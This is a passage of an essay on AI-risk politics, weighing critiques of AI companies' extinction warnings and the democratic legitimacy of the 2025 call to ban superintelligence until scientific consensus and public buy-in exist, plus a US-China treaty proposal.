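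Westerstrand and colleagues' point about speakers' interests doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible. Sam Altman warned of extinction while running a company that was trying to build superintelligence. Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter while apparently investing in his own AI company. OpenAI called for regulation in public and lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law. Westerstrand and colleagues suggest that frightening warnings make a product look powerful, and that AI companies gain control of the debate by supplying both the hopes and the fears. They also criticise Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, who presented the extinction warning to the United Nations as an "expert consensus" while his government was trying to make Britain an AI superpower.

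Westerstrand and colleagues admit that some speakers with an interest in the warning may be sincere. Some of the people giving the warning have also changed since 2024. Jacob Coxon had already resigned from Anthropic when he accused it of acting irresponsibly, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed a bill that would ban what their employers are trying to build. A warning that could get the speaker fired is better evidence of sincerity than one that could attract investors. It still makes sense to be suspicious of the companies themselves. The best response to a speaker with an interest is to check the evidence, but Anthropic won't show much of it even to a parliamentary committee.

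On rightness, Westerstrand and colleagues argue that the warning depends on longtermism, the view that we should judge actions mainly by their effects on the far future. It doesn't have to, because anyone who agrees with Evan Hubinger that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10% has reason enough to worry about people who are already alive. Their complaint about who gets a say is much stronger. They point out that OpenAI used low-paid workers in Kenya to label data for ChatGPT. Those workers had no vote on whether to build it, and few people in poorer countries would get to vote on whether to stop AI development. This complaint applies to the companies at least as much as to their critics.

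Westerstrand and colleagues test only one side of the argument. Investors who say that AI is safe enough, or that regulation would ruin the industry, also claim to be right about the facts and sincere, and many of them have more money at stake. The quality of a movement's warnings also can't establish whether it is democratic, because even a true and sincere warning could lead to a law that no citizen helped shape.

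### Scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in"

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence gives both scientists and the public a formal role. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the signatories ask for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

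The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. That number should be treated with some caution, because the forum user plex (2025) noticed in *Statement on Superintelligence* that people could also sign through the campaign site Eko, which seemed to check signatures less strictly but count them towards the same total.

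Because the ban ends only when both conditions hold, scientists and the public can each keep it in place. If scientists came to agree that superintelligence would be safe but most people still didn't want it, the ban would stay. Requiring public support is the opposite of technocracy, because it lets people refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, such as not wanting one company to own the most capable mind in the world. Genetically modified food met similar opposition. Major scientific bodies judged the approved crops as safe to eat as ordinary ones, but many Europeans kept refusing them, partly because they disliked the power of seed companies.

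Suppose that most people want superintelligence, perhaps because they hope it will cure their parents' dementia, while scientists still disagree about whether anyone could control it. The ban would again stay in place, and this time the experts would have overruled the public. The signatories could answer that dementia patients in one country have no right to risk everyone else's lives, and that people can lift a ban later but can't reverse extinction. These are good moral reasons for caution, but scientists have no special authority to judge them.

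The word "safely" makes this worse. Even if scientists agreed on the chance of disaster, somebody would still have to decide whether that chance was acceptable, as with METR's judgement that Anthropic's risk was low. The signatories leave that decision to the scientists and ask the public for "buy-in", which usually means accepting somebody else's plan.

It isn't clear how anyone would measure buy-in either. A poll would be the easiest way, but polls on SB 1047 gave nearly opposite answers depending on what respondents had read. The institute's own poll found that people trusted international scientific organisations most to make these decisions, so many would probably follow the scientists, and the two conditions might rarely conflict. That would make the public's veto less useful, unless people could first question the scientists and raise their own worries.

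The condition of public buy-in is also easy to leave out. The opening of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) mentions the need for scientific consensus but not for buy-in. Scher and colleagues quote both conditions and present their proposal as one way to carry out such a ban. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and restrict some AI research. An executive council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement. The conditions they suggest for lifting the ban are mostly a successful record of alignment research, agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders could add others, such as dealing with unemployment, but Scher and colleagues don't include public consent.

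They defend the plan against the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that, without a halt, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. Control by two governments would be an improvement if both were accountable to others, but Chinese voters can't remove their government, and most of the world would have no seat on the council at the start. A treaty that required "strong public buy-in" would have to specify which public it meant and how people in Lagos or Shanghai could refuse.
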